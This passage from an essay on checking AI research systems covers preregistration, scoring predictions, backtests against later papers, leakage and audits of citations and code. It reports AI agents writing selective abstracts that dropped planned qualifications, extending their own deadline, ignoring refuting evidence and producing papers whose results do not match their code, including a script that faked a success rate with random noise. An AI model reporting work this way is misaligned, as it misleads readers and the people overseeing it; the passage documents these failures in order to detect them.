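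The second agent is a problem for this proposal because it was told to find no effect and found none. An agent with the same freedom might "refute" a true claim by finding one defensible analysis in which the effect disappears. An attempt to refute a claim therefore needs its own plan, listing the checks and the result that would count against the claim.

### Freezing the system

Vaccaro lists 31 choices that can change the result of an experiment with AI agents and sorts them into seven groups, from model selection to reporting. Some, such as dropping outliers after seeing the results, are familiar from older research. Others are new, such as switching to another model version, rewording the prompt, giving one condition more computing time, or repeating only the failed responses.

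Vaccaro proposes a registration template to limit these choices. Under it, researchers record the exact model version, its settings, the full prompts, any documents the model can retrieve, and the limits on time and retries. They also name the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for excluding responses. If an AI judge will score the answers, they specify its version and prompt too. They disclose how many prompts and models they tried while developing the experiment, and confirm that they haven't begun collecting data.

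Vaccaro wrote the template for behavioural experiments with AI agents as participants, such as economic games. In these experiments, the prompt is part of what the researcher is studying, and changing it can reverse the finding. Vaccaro demonstrated this with anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Varying the model, prompt, question and other details produced 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

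The test of K doesn't depend on most of this list, because the wording of a prompt can't change how a rat's nerve heals. The details matter for estimating how often the system's claims turn out to be true. If researchers ran the system 50 times and registered only the most promising compound, a success would show little about a typical run. The plan for K therefore records the number of runs and the rule for choosing between them. To predict how the system will perform next time, researchers also need to use the same model version and prompts.

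Researchers can easily time-stamp a plan by depositing it in a public archive or publishing its hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone edits the file. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, registered hashes of every file in an AI research system before the main test runs. An outside clock is safer than the system's own. In three of Fujimura's five runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds, so Fujimura took all times from separate records. Even a perfect time-stamp shows only that the plan existed by a certain date, and someone may already have seen the result by then.

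### Scoring a batch

A single success is weak evidence of how well a system predicts. Suppose the system registers 20 predictions like the one about K, each for a different compound, and researchers test them all. To judge the number that succeed, they need a base rate, which is the share of such predictions that would succeed if the compounds were chosen without the system. They can estimate it by testing compounds drawn at random from the same collection, under the same rules.

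If the base rate is 30%, six successes out of 20 would be normal. The chance of at least k successes is the sum, for every i from k to 20, of

C(20, i) × 0.3^i × 0.7^(20 − i)

where C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose which i predictions succeed. The table compares this with two other success rates.

| Correct out of 20 | If 30% succeed | If 40% succeed | If 60% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 11% | 40% | 94% |
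| 12 or more | 0.5% | 6% | 60% |

If the base rate is 30%, a system with no insight would get at least nine of 20 predictions right about one time in nine, so nine correct predictions are weak evidence of insight. Such a system would get 12 or more right only about 0.5% of the time, while a system that is right 60% of the time is over 100 times as likely to do so. But if the true base rate is 40%, the chance of reaching 12 by luck rises to about 6%, so the researchers should estimate the base rate carefully.

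The calculation also assumes that the predictions succeed or fail independently. If all 20 rely on the same paper about enzyme E, one mistake in that paper could make most of them fail. With a correlation of 0.1 between each pair, 20 predictions provide only about as much evidence as seven independent ones, according to the formula given earlier for correlated results.

Counting successes ignores the system's stated probabilities. The Brier score includes them by averaging the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time always scores 0.25. A system with 12 successes out of 20 would score 0.24 if it had given each prediction a 60% chance, but 0.33 if it had given each a 90% chance. In the second case, the system chose good compounds, but its probabilities were so overconfident that it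 scored worse than if it had answered 50% every time.

### Repairing a faulty plan

Plans for automated research often include software, which can have bugs. In *Patching the Protocol*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe repairs to three of their own registered studies, classifying each repair by the kind of defect and by whether the repair was made before or after data collection. In each study, a language model proposed rules written as code, and a separate program checked them.

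| Defect | What happened | What it might be for K |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental: the procedure breaks down | A scheduling study crashed after producing 37 pairs of test problems | The microscope software can't open some of the images |
| Feasibility: the plan can't work as written | Payment rules had to give 20 workers at least 3 units each from a budget of 50 | The dose is too low for K to reach the nerve |
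| Correctness: the measurement is wrong | Scoring one candidate altered the data for the next, so every candidate got the same score | The software includes healthy tissue in the scar area |

The crash was the least dangerous of these problems because nobody could miss it. The payment rules needed a budget of 60 units but had only 50, so every proposal would have failed, and the researchers might have concluded that language models can't design payment schemes. They found this in a trial run, raised the budget to 100 and discarded the trial data. The scoring bug was worse because the program ran normally and produced plausible numbers, but they caught that in a trial run too.

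Chen and colleagues allow repairs before data collection if researchers log each change and the reason for it. For repairs made after data collection, the log must also include a check that anyone can rerun to confirm that the existing data are still sound. For the scheduling study, they confirmed that all 37 pairs met the condition the faulty code had failed to handle. They forbid any change to the criteria, thresholds or scoring once data exist.

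They suspect that no such check could make data from a faulty measurement usable. This seems too strict for K. Researchers who kept the microscope slides could correct the software and remeasure every slide, as long as the person correcting it didn't know which rats had received K.

Their evidence is also limited to three repairs, which they made and classified themselves. They admit that they chose the new budget by judgement, not by a rule fixed in advance. They also revised the rule for an analysis comparing their studies after the rule proved unworkable for some of the results. They logged this change before rerunning the analysis, but acknowledge that they would have prohibited such a change within one of the original studies.

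### Whether systems keep to their plans

Stating what result would refute a proposal does not seem to make the proposal better. Wang and colleagues compared proposals with and without this field filled in, and an AI judge did not consistently prefer the complete version. When the judge scored five qualities separately, how well a proposal could be refuted was the sole deciding factor in only 1 of 180 comparisons. When the researchers deliberately spoiled the field, however, the judge preferred the intact proposal all 40 times, so the models may have filled it in about equally well. Nobody carried out the proposed tests, so the study shows only how the judge rated the written proposals. The field is still useful because others can hold the proposer to it.

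Fujimura's experiment shows why someone has to check an AI's claims against the plan it set before the test. An AI agent chose its own research questions, planned and ran the studies on a laptop, and wrote five papers. In run 018, it asked whether a new kind of satellite data helps to match wetlands with similar patterns of flooding. Its plan included controls with scrambled data, and a rule for qualifying the claim if the controls did as well as the real data. The controls did as well, but the agent's draft abstract reported the improvement without qualifying it.

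An AI reviewer from a different company's model family, with access to the plan and the records, caught the omission. The agent then changed its main result to say that it had not established that the satellite data caused an improvement. In run 017, the reviewer found that the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. Two of the five drafts therefore had selective abstracts, although the agent had written plans for both. The reviewer could reproduce the reported numbers in all five, so rerunning the code alone would not have exposed either problem.

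The human researcher, Fujimura, also departed from a plan. Fujimura had registered five runs, not counting an earlier pilot. After seeing three results, Fujimura decided to count the pilot and cancel the last run, and disclosed this as a deviation. Readers can judge the change only because they can compare it with the original plan.

In *OmniScientist*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) use software to enforce some of the rules. Their system analyses a dataset and writes a paper, but it can't finish a stage until its output passes checks written in code. One check compares the reported numbers with what the programs printed. Another requires a correction for every statistical test the system ran, including the ones it dropped.

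Over 36 runs, about two thirds of the rejections were for selective reporting. Typically, the system had run many analyses, and the draft treated a non-significant result as a finding. Only one rejection was for a number the system couldn't trace to its own output. Selective reporting was a much more common problem in this system than invented data, and registration is meant to address it. These counts include only what the checks caught, so they don't measure how much selective reporting went undetected.

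These checks are also weaker than a registered plan because the software picks a paper's headline from the supported findings after the results are known, although another rule requires the headline to come from a primary test. In a study of earthquake recordings, for example, the system refuted the hypothesis about instrument types that it had set in advance. It led instead with the finding that 21.7% of recordings labelled as noise contained signs of real events. That may be fair, since the system had set out to measure this share, but a plan naming one main outcome would have made clear which result should lead the paper.

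Systems may be slow to revise a belief even when they report that it has been refuted. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 25,000 agent runs in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of the recorded runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. A person or a simple program, rather than the system that made the prediction, should therefore apply the rule for success or failure.

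### Cheap predictions and expensive tests

Bisht and colleagues propose a central public registry where AI systems would have to submit each hypothesis they generate, in machine-readable form, before starting any simulation or automated laboratory test. Human researchers often find registration a burden, but a developer can build it into a system as one automatic request, so skipping it would take a deliberate decision. The registry would also collect failed hypotheses, which journals seldom publish and which future systems could learn from. Bisht and colleagues admit that getting everyone to take part would be hard.

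Because registering a prediction takes little effort, a developer could have a system register thousands and later advertise the few that came true. If 100 systems with no predictive skill each register 20 predictions, and each prediction has a 30% chance of being right, there is about a 40% chance that at least one system gets 12 or more right. A registry that displayed only successes would make this problem worse. Each prediction therefore has to belong to a batch whose size is public, and developers have to report the whole batch, including predictions that nobody tested.

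Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments make registration more necessary, because they make it easier to keep searching until something works. This is a reply to Horton and colleagues, economists who doubted that registration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro seems right about experiments on AI agents, where the search leaves no trace in the paper. The worry is smaller for K, since nobody can repeat the rat experiment that quickly. But a system can quickly search existing data about K first, and the plan should disclose any such search.

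A large set of registered predictions can also contain few distinct ideas. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four companies for hypotheses that would extend published papers. In materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ones by their measure of variety, and taking the ten from ten different models raised this only to 3.6. If several systems register nearly the same prediction and it comes true, a registry should not count it as several independent successes.

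For many claims, testing is the slowest step. Bisht and colleagues note that in the search for battery materials, calculating one material's stability by computer takes hours and gives only an indirect answer, while trying to make the material can take months. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, of which other researchers had independently made 736 by the time of publication.

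If a system registers 1,000 predictions and researchers can test only 20, choosing those 20 at random would let them estimate the system's overall success rate. Twelve successes would put that rate between about 36% and 81%. This is imprecise, but testing the 20 most promising predictions would not give a reliable estimate for the other 980. The developer can't know in advance which predictions will be chosen, so padding the list with weak ones would lower the expected score.

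Researchers can also plan to run a quick test before a slower one. For K, they might first measure whether it lowers enzyme E in nerve tissue, which takes days, and drop the rat experiment if it doesn't. That result would refute the proposed mechanism, although K might still reduce scarring in some other way. Lower E levels would not show that K reduces scarring, so the plan must keep the two predictions separate.

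A researcher can still run the test in secret and register the prediction afterwards. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can always lie, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier, especially if researchers must also share raw outputs. The protection is stronger if someone else holds the results until the prediction is registered.

### Room for exploration

Critics also worry that registration discourages unplanned discoveries. Vaccaro answers that researchers may explore freely if they label the results exploratory, and can then register a new test of anything surprising. Plans can also specify changes in advance. In Vaccaro's example, a researcher commits to using harder questions if participants in a trial run answer more than 90% correctly.

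Li and colleagues give an example of exploration followed by a fixed test. Their system found that lungs with pneumonia looked more mottled than healthy ones in chest X-rays of children. It turned this into a measure of how much the texture varied across the lung, and fixed the hypothesis that this variation would separate the two groups regardless of the average texture. The groups differed by 1.29 standard deviations in the images set aside for testing and by 1.26 in those used for development.

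A stricter plan would also have set a minimum improvement for the new measure. Average texture alone separated the groups with a score of 0.840, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and adding patchiness raised the score to 0.851. Li and colleagues present the gain as significant, but without a preset minimum, readers have to decide whether 0.011 matters.

A second test takes little work when spare data already exist, as they did here. It takes much more when the unexpected result comes from an animal experiment. If the rats that received K had thicker nerves as well as smaller scars, confirming this might take another 60 rats and another month, and some groups would be tempted to write the paper as if they had predicted the thicker nerves. A dated plan lets readers check whether they did.

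## Tests against later and hidden results

Registering a prediction means waiting for the result. For compound K the wait is about a month, but a claim about a drug's long-term effects, or about a planet that only the next telescope can observe, may take years to settle. Researchers can avoid the wait with a date cut-off test, also called a backtest, in which they give the system only older papers and compare its predictions with what other scientists published later. They can also ask the system to predict results that a laboratory has obtained but not yet published. In both cases the answer already exists when the system makes its prediction, so the test is quick, but the answer can leak to the system.

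### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two groups of medical papers. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, makes platelets less likely to clump and relaxes blood vessels. The other reported that people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have thicker blood, stickier platelets and vessels that tighten too readily. Papers in one group hardly ever cited papers in the other. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. His inference has the same form as the one that K reduces nerve scarring. Three years later, doctors reported a small controlled trial in which fish oil delayed symptoms in the cold for patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not for those who had it because of another disease.

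Other researchers wrote programs to find such links, and often tested whether the programs could recover the fish oil link from papers published before 1986. A single known example is a poor test because a developer can adjust a program until it finds that example. In 2009 Meliha Yetisgen-Yildiz and Wanda Pratt proposed a broader test. They split the medical literature at a date, had programs propose links from the older part, and counted how many of the proposed pairs of terms first appeared together in the newer part.

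This provides many answers instead of one. But two terms can appear together in a paper that finds no connection between them, so a program can score well by predicting what people will study, regardless of what they find. Tests of language models often have the same weakness.

### Sixty predictions about X-ray binaries

*Sibyl*, a project presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested an AI system's predictions about X-ray binaries, in which a neutron star or black hole draws gas from a companion star. The system used papers from before 2015 to write 60 predictions, each with a condition that would refute it. One was that neutron stars with stronger magnetic fields would be fainter in radio waves. A prediction counted as confirmed if an independent later paper reported an effect in the predicted direction, using data that nobody had before 2015. Eleven of the 60 predictions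 (18%) were confirmed.

Of the other 49, later work refuted or weakened four and could test 22 only in part, and nobody had tested the remaining 23. The success rate is therefore 18% of all the predictions but 73% of the 15 with a clear outcome. The lower figure is calculated by counting untested ideas as failures, while using the higher one means assuming that they would have done as well as the tested ones, which is doubtful if astronomers tend to test the more likely ideas first.

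An audit then found that four of the 11 confirmed predictions had drawn on papers from after the cut-off. Leaving them out gives 7 of 56, or 12.5%. It also found that another confirmed prediction cited a real paper for something the paper didn't contain, and counting only that one as a failure gives 17%. *Sibyl* calls the rate robust, at 12.5–18%, but also calls the results preliminary. Sampling error is a larger source of doubt, because 11 successes in 60 are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 30%.

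The system used versions of Anthropic's Claude trained on text written long after 2015. The developer could keep later papers out of the documents the system read, but not out of the models' training data, and the audit could not examine what the models had retained from it. There was also no comparison with random pairings of older findings, so the share of arbitrary predictions about X-ray binaries that would have come true is unknown.

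### What counts as a hit

*Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the memory problem by using recent papers. The system reads machine-learning papers from 2024 and 2025 in two-month batches, updates its notes on a topic, and proposes about three hypotheses after each batch. A hypothesis counts as a hit if at least one paper from the later validation period matches it with a score of at least 6 out of 10. One AI judge discards weak matches, and a stronger one, GPT-4o, gives the final score based on whether the hypothesis and the paper share the same problem, a similar method and a similar predicted observation.

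By this measure, 5.8% of the hypotheses were hits, compared with 3.0% when the researchers gave a model all the papers at once. Tao and colleagues give more prominence to the 36 of 50 topics (72%) on which the system produced at least one hit. The number of attempts explains most of that result. If each hypothesis has a 5.8% chance, 17 independent ones will include at least one hit about 64% of the time. Tao and colleagues reasonably argue that a researcher scouting a topic needs only one good idea, but the researcher still has to work out which of the 17 it is.

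A hit also shows only that someone later pursued a similar idea. In November 2024, for example, the system generated the hypothesis that combining certain techniques would make training language models on human feedback more stable. The matching paper, from February 2026, combined similar techniques for the same purpose. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they treat a later paper pursuing the same direction as evidence that a hypothesis was good. This measure favours popular directions. In a more elaborate version of their system, 3.8% of hypotheses drawn from several papers with similar conclusions were hits, compared with 0.8% of those drawn from papers that contradicted each other.

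A similarity score is hard to interpret without reference points. In *PRESCIENCE*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models the most important references of a real AI paper, asked for its title and abstract, and had an AI judge score the result from 1 to 10 for similarity to the original. GPT-5 averaged 5.64. A paraphrase of the real abstract scored 10 and a randomly chosen reference scored 4.31, so GPT-5 was less than a quarter of the way from repeating an old paper to describing the new one.

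Ajith and colleagues also simulated 12 months of AI research, starting in October 2024. For each simulated day, their program sampled the number of papers to generate, assembled teams of authors and chose the earlier work each team would build on. GPT-5 then wrote the titles and abstracts, which later teams could build on in turn. The simulated papers were less varied than the real ones from the same period, and they became more like earlier simulated papers as the year went on. The teams and references were more varied than in reality, so the narrowing probably came from GPT-5.

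The simulation suggests that date cut-off tests, like registries, should not count several similar predictions as separate successes when they match the same later paper. It didn't test whether any simulated paper was true.

### Predicting one experiment

Questions about a particular experiment leave less room for lenient matching. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues wrote 405 questions based on physics, biology and chemistry papers published after March 2025. Each question describes an experiment's set-up and asks for its outcome in multiple-choice, short-answer or numerical form. The models they tested answered 14–26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%.

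The experts were much better than the models at knowing when they could predict. They were right about 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable, and about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without running the experiment. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. A laboratory could save money by skipping experiments whose outcomes an expert considers predictable, but it couldn't use these models in the same way. The models date from late 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

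A model can also recognise a plausible mechanism without knowing whether it will work. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. GPT-5.4 picked the right mechanism from four options 79% of the time. When asked whether an advance would happen, no model scored above 53%, but always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

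Some of the questions describe the real result, and others describe an altered version. The altered versions are useful because a system that says yes to every plausible proposal will get them wrong. GPT-5.4 wrongly predicted that nobody would show by December 2025 that a certain type of drug could strengthen morphine's pain relief in mice without worsening its side effects. It also wrongly predicted that someone would show that the drug did not strengthen the pain relief.

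### The gene-transfer hypothesis

The best-known test against an unpublished result involved Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell, but to get into a new cell it needs a tail, which it takes from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. A given tail fits only certain bacteria, yet the team had found identical cf-PICIs in different species.

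Their experiments had shown that cf-PICI shells can join up with tails from several kinds of phage, and that each kind of tail gives access to different bacteria. Before publishing this, the team gave the co-scientist a short description of the background and asked how cf-PICIs come to be in so many species. Two days later it returned a ranked list of hypotheses. The first was that cf-PICIs use tails from diverse phages to widen their range of hosts. Penadés told the BBC that he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and that the company said it did not. The team published its account in *Cell* in 2025 and said the top hypothesis matched the mechanism it had confirmed.

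Much of the reasoning towards the hidden experimental result was available to the system. Michael Le Page pointed out in *New Scientist* in 2025 that its inputs included the team's own 2023 paper, whose title stated that these elements steal phage tails to spread. The remaining step was to propose that the tails could come from a wider range of phages. Penadés replied that the pieces were all public but scattered, and that the system had put them together. Le Page also reported that the team had originally assumed a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages in the same cell, which may be why it didn't take this step sooner.

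The system seems both to have drawn a correct conclusion that specialists had missed for a time and to have started from a paper that had nearly reached it. Starting from that paper makes the success weaker evidence that the system could find a mechanism with less help. It doesn't make the hypothesis worthless, since Swanson's inference also started from published findings. Running the system again without the 2023 paper would show how much the result depended on it.

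The question may also have helped the system, since the scientists who wrote it knew the answer and knew there was something to explain. A single question also can't show how often the system is right. To estimate that, many laboratories would have to submit unpublished results, including dull and negative ones, before anyone saw the system's answers.

### Knowledge from after the cut-off

The easiest way to keep later knowledge out of a test is to tell the model to ignore it, but models often fail to do so. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ExAnte*, asked models from 2024 to imagine it was an earlier date and list notable computer-science papers published by then. With a plain request, the leakage rate ranged from 66% to 82% across models, and none of the five prompting methods brought it below 38%.

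Instructions worked better for share prices. Telling GPT-4o not to use later information cut its leakage from 87% to 7%. But the average gap between its forecasts and human analysts' forecasts grew from $72 to $491, so it may have avoided the real price largely by making implausible forecasts.

The wording of a date limit also affects how much later knowledge leaks into a model's answers. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that "Assume today is" a certain date let through more later knowledge than "Use only information available before" that date, although both set the same limit. Instructions also worked better before the question than after it. They trained two small models to judge whether an answer respected the cut-off, which lowered leakage by about 40 percentage points. In a test of new hypotheses, leakage could be harder to see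 than a wrong date, since a model might favour a true idea only because later papers made it sound familiar.

Results published after the model's training ended are safer to use, as long as the dates are right. For *BioStudyBench*, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) looked for the earliest appearance of each paper anywhere, which ruled out 95 candidates that had already come out as preprints. They also rechecked the date of every document the system's search tools returned, because database dates proved unreliable. Such a test is no longer safe for newer models trained on data from the same period.

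Leakage doesn't always make a large difference. If a model forecasts better because it remembers the outcomes, its accuracy should fall for events after its training cut-off. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports no such fall for four leading models when compared with two others whose accuracy should not change at the dates tested. The test could have missed a small effect.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) reports a similar result in astronomy. GPT-4.1 wrote research questions from papers published before each of four cut-off dates. Later papers answered 14.7% of the questions for the three dates within the model's training period and 16.0% for the date after it. Mao suggests that the questions were so broad that remembering a particular result was little help. Memory would be more useful for a specific prediction, such as the one about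 K.

### Later papers can be wrong or missing

Even without leakage, a date cut-off test depends on the accuracy of the papers it uses as answers. Mao gives the example of the planet HD 209458 b. An influential 2017 analysis suggested that its atmosphere contained surprisingly little water. A system given papers up to 2020 generated the question of whether the low value was real or came from the method of analysis. By 2025, three further analyses had found a normal amount of water. A test with a 2014 cut-off, scored in 2018, would have counted a prediction of low water as a success.

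It makes sense to require more than one independent confirmation, and to record the papers used to decide each score so that others can revise it. This won't help if the system and the later authors all relied on the same mistaken paper.

A true prediction can also go unconfirmed because nobody has tested it, or because nobody can yet. One of Mao's questions, about carbon dioxide on the planets of the star TRAPPIST-1, had to wait for the James Webb Space Telescope. If a negative result is never published, someone searching the literature would count the refuted prediction as untested, making the success rate among settled predictions look too high.

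### Random and shuffled predictions

A hit rate, such as the success rate of registered predictions, needs a base rate for comparison. Mao measured one for questions about the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system. One set of questions used a fixed template to ask whether the main results of randomly chosen papers from before 2021 would hold up. For another, GPT-4.1 read a sample of older abstracts and wrote the most valuable questions it could. Two more sets came from a simple program that looked for conflicts between papers, such as one reporting a molecule on a planet and another failing to find it. An AI judge then compared all the questions with papers from 2021 onwards.

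| Source of the 125 questions | Later work addressed the question at least in part, or asked it too | Later work answered it |
|---|---|---|
| Random papers, fixed template | 73% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 asked directly | 96% | 15% |
| Conflicts between papers, fixed template | 77% | 25% |
| Conflicts between papers, worded by GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% |

Astronomers also took up 73% of the random questions, so the 96% rate shows less foresight than it would seem to on its own. The difference between 15% and 11% answered could easily be chance. The questions built on conflicts did clearly better once GPT-4.1 had worded them. A question counts as answered even if the answer is no, so these rates measure success at asking questions that science can settle, not at making true claims.

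A shuffled control tests the judge instead of the predictions. Mao took 90 questions and gave the judge the later papers retrieved for a different question. It should have found almost no connection, but it reported one for 20% of the questions, compared with 74% when the papers were the right ones. Suppose that a share t of the questions have real matches, that the judge always recognises these, and that it wrongly accepts a share s of the rest. Then

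observed rate = t + (1 − t)s, so t = (observed rate − s) / (1 − s)

With an observed rate of 74% and s = 20%, the real rate is about 68%. The correction is small because the observed rate is high. The hit rate in *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* is only 5.8%, so a judge that wrongly accepted 3% of hypotheses would account for about half the hits. Tao and colleagues report no shuffled control, so the size of this effect is unknown.

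The shuffled papers should be close enough to the topic that a judge could mistake them for confirmation. For K, they might be later papers about other compounds and nerve scarring, since any judge would reject papers from an unrelated field. Researchers can also reverse the prediction. If a judge accepts the same paper as confirming both "K reduces scarring" and "K increases scarring", it is matching topics and ignoring results.

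People are also unreliable judges for this task. When two people labelled Mao's 90 questions, their agreement scored 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages in the table therefore depend on the judge. Comparisons between the rows are more reliable, because when Mao repeated several of them with three AI judges, some ended in ties but none reversed.

A comparison also needs enough predictions. Suppose random pairings of older findings had produced five confirmed predictions out of 60 about X-ray binaries, against the system's 11. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in seven.

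The base rate of correct predictions is sometimes high. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 biomedical papers published after its training cut-off. It reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, but among the papers that had found an effect, it correctly predicted the direction and statistical significance 83% of the time. This task is much easier than SciPredict's because the direction of an effect is often easy to guess from the question.

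To see what the data added, Li and colleagues removed most of the findings that GPT-6 Sol could guess and built 25 tasks from the remaining ones. Eight models passed 24–51% of the tasks from prior knowledge alone and 56–95% when they could search the literature and analyse data. A research system that had predicted 85% of the original findings after reading thousands of papers would barely have improved on guessing from the question.

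## Tracing each claim to its source

An audit of a claim's sources tests the basis for the claim. It can begin as soon as the system finishes its report, because the papers, data and code already exist.

The auditor first splits the report into claims. "K lowers enzyme E and reduces nerve scarring" contains two, and one could be true without the other. The auditor then follows each claim–source link, the recorded connection from a claim to the passage, data or code meant to support it. They label the claim supported if the source backs it up, contradicted if the source conflicts with it, and unverifiable if there isn't enough material to decide.

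Auditors often use a language model to split a text into claims, but the model can miss some, and those go unaudited. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested such a splitter on 50 biomedical abstracts in which people had marked every sentence that made a claim. The splitter recovered 88% of those claims. On 50 paragraphs from another collection, where an older language model had written the reference claims, it recovered 62%. *SciTrue* (Tan, Li and Gahegan, 2026) goes further by splitting each claim into components and linking each component to its own source, so that a reader can see which part lacks one.

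### Five ways for a citation to fail

A citation can go wrong at several points. The table uses the citation of paper A for the statement that K lowers E.

| Question | How the citation could fail |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The system made up paper A |
| Can a reader open it? | The link is dead, or the paper is behind a paywall |
| Is it relevant? | Paper A is about making K and never mentions E |
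| Does it report this? | Paper A measured E and found no change |
| Were the conditions the same? | E fell, but only in cells in a dish, at a dose that would kill an animal |

A program can answer the first two questions, but the last may need someone who knows the field. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured how much the answers to these questions differ. They gave research questions to 14 language models with web search and extracted every cited link with the sentences that relied on it. They then scored whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the sentence's facts. A language model made the last two judgements, and people reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts to calibrate it.

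For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported the facts only 39% to 77% of the time. For GPT-5.4, 94% of the citations were relevant and 48% supported the sentence. A reader who only checks that a few links lead to relevant pages will therefore learn little about whether the sentences are right.

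These figures may exaggerate the problem. A citation at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, including any that were the model's own comments. A page that didn't mention a fact scored the same as one that contradicted it. The judge of relevance read at most 5,000 characters of each page, and if the fact check had the same limit, it would have missed any support further down. The link score also combines the first two questions, since an invented address and a paywalled paper both fail.

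Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. With a limit of two, the cited pages supported the facts 79% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 80% for Claude Opus 4.6. With a limit of 150, those rates fell to 17% and 58%, although more than 92% of the links still worked and were relevant. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, in which a model mixes up facts from many sources. Longer searches may also lead to more specific claims, which are harder to support. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but either would matter for a research system that reads 1,500 papers in a run.

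### Links for a new claim

Suppose the system writes "K reduces nerve scarring" and cites papers A and B. Both citations lead to real, relevant papers, but neither paper reports this effect. A strict auditor would call the claim unsupported, and a lenient one might pass it because each paper supplies part of the argument. Neither verdict helps much, because a new claim has to go beyond its sources.

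A better record links the premises to their sources and marks the inference drawn from them as the system's own. Suppose paper A reports measurements of E in rat livers, and paper B reports worse scarring in mice with unusually high E.

| Step | Statement | Link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K lowers E in rat liver | The measurement in paper A |
| 2 | Mice with high E have worse nerve scarring | The comparison in paper B |
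| 3 | K also lowers E in nerves | None; the system's assumption |
| 4 | Lowering E reduces scarring in animals with normal levels | None; the system's assumption |
| 5 | K reduces nerve scarring | Inference from steps 1 to 4 |

An auditor can read the papers to check whether they report steps 1 and 2, but can't verify steps 3 and 4 from them. Step 4 is easy to overlook. Paper B is about the harm from too much E, and animals with normal levels might not benefit from having less.

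The record also shows where the doubt lies. Suppose a scientist gives steps 1 and 2 a 90% chance each, step 3 a 50% chance and step 4 a 40% chance, and treats them as independent. The chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 16%. Even if reading the papers made the scientist certain of steps 1 and 2, the figure would rise only to 20%. Finding that K lowers E in nerve tissue would then double it to 40%, so the next day's work should probably go into that measurement and not into more reading. (K might also reduce scarring in some way that has nothing to do with E, which this calculation leaves out.)

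### Comparing a paper with its code

When a research system runs its own experiments, its sources include programs and result files. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues used an AI coding agent to audit papers against these sources. The agent extracts each numerical result and figure label as a claim, then reads the code and logs for conflicts. If reading doesn't settle the matter, it runs the code. It then gives the claim one of six verdicts: verified, unverifiable because code is missing, unverifiable because evidence is insufficient, or one of three forms of fabrication, depending on whether the mismatch is in the data, the experiment or the reported result.

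An agent checked 6,978 claims from 144 papers, some written by three automated research systems and the others submitted to a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author. It verified 50.0% of the claims, could not verify 28.8% and classed 21.2% as fabricated. Most of the fabricated claims concerned the experiments, where the code did something other than what the paper described.

"Fabrication" here means any mismatch between the paper and the code or the code's results, including one caused by an honest bug. But some cases fit the ordinary meaning. One conference paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, which its script had produced by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. A language model classified 45% of the experiment fabrications as cases where simulated or fixed values had replaced part of the experiment.

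Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 claims that the agent had flagged in a sample of 30 papers, a precision of 98.6%. They did not look for fabrications that the agent had missed, and there were probably many. A second agent, OpenAI's Codex, flagged 337 claims in the same papers, and the experts confirmed 270 of them. If both agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, the first agent found at most about 53% of the fabrications (142 of at least 270). The true fabrication rate in these papers may therefore be well above 21.2%.

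The rate also varied between systems, from 0.4% of claims for the newest, FARS, to 53.6% for MLR-Agent, so the average depends heavily on which papers the researchers chose. At the conference, 59.3% of the accepted papers they audited contained at least one fabrication, compared with 81.5% of the rejected ones. AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 13.8% of the fabricated claims. When they caught one, it was usually because the paper contradicted itself. Such a reviewer would find little to notice in a paper with consistent text and faulty code.

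### Real numbers in the wrong place

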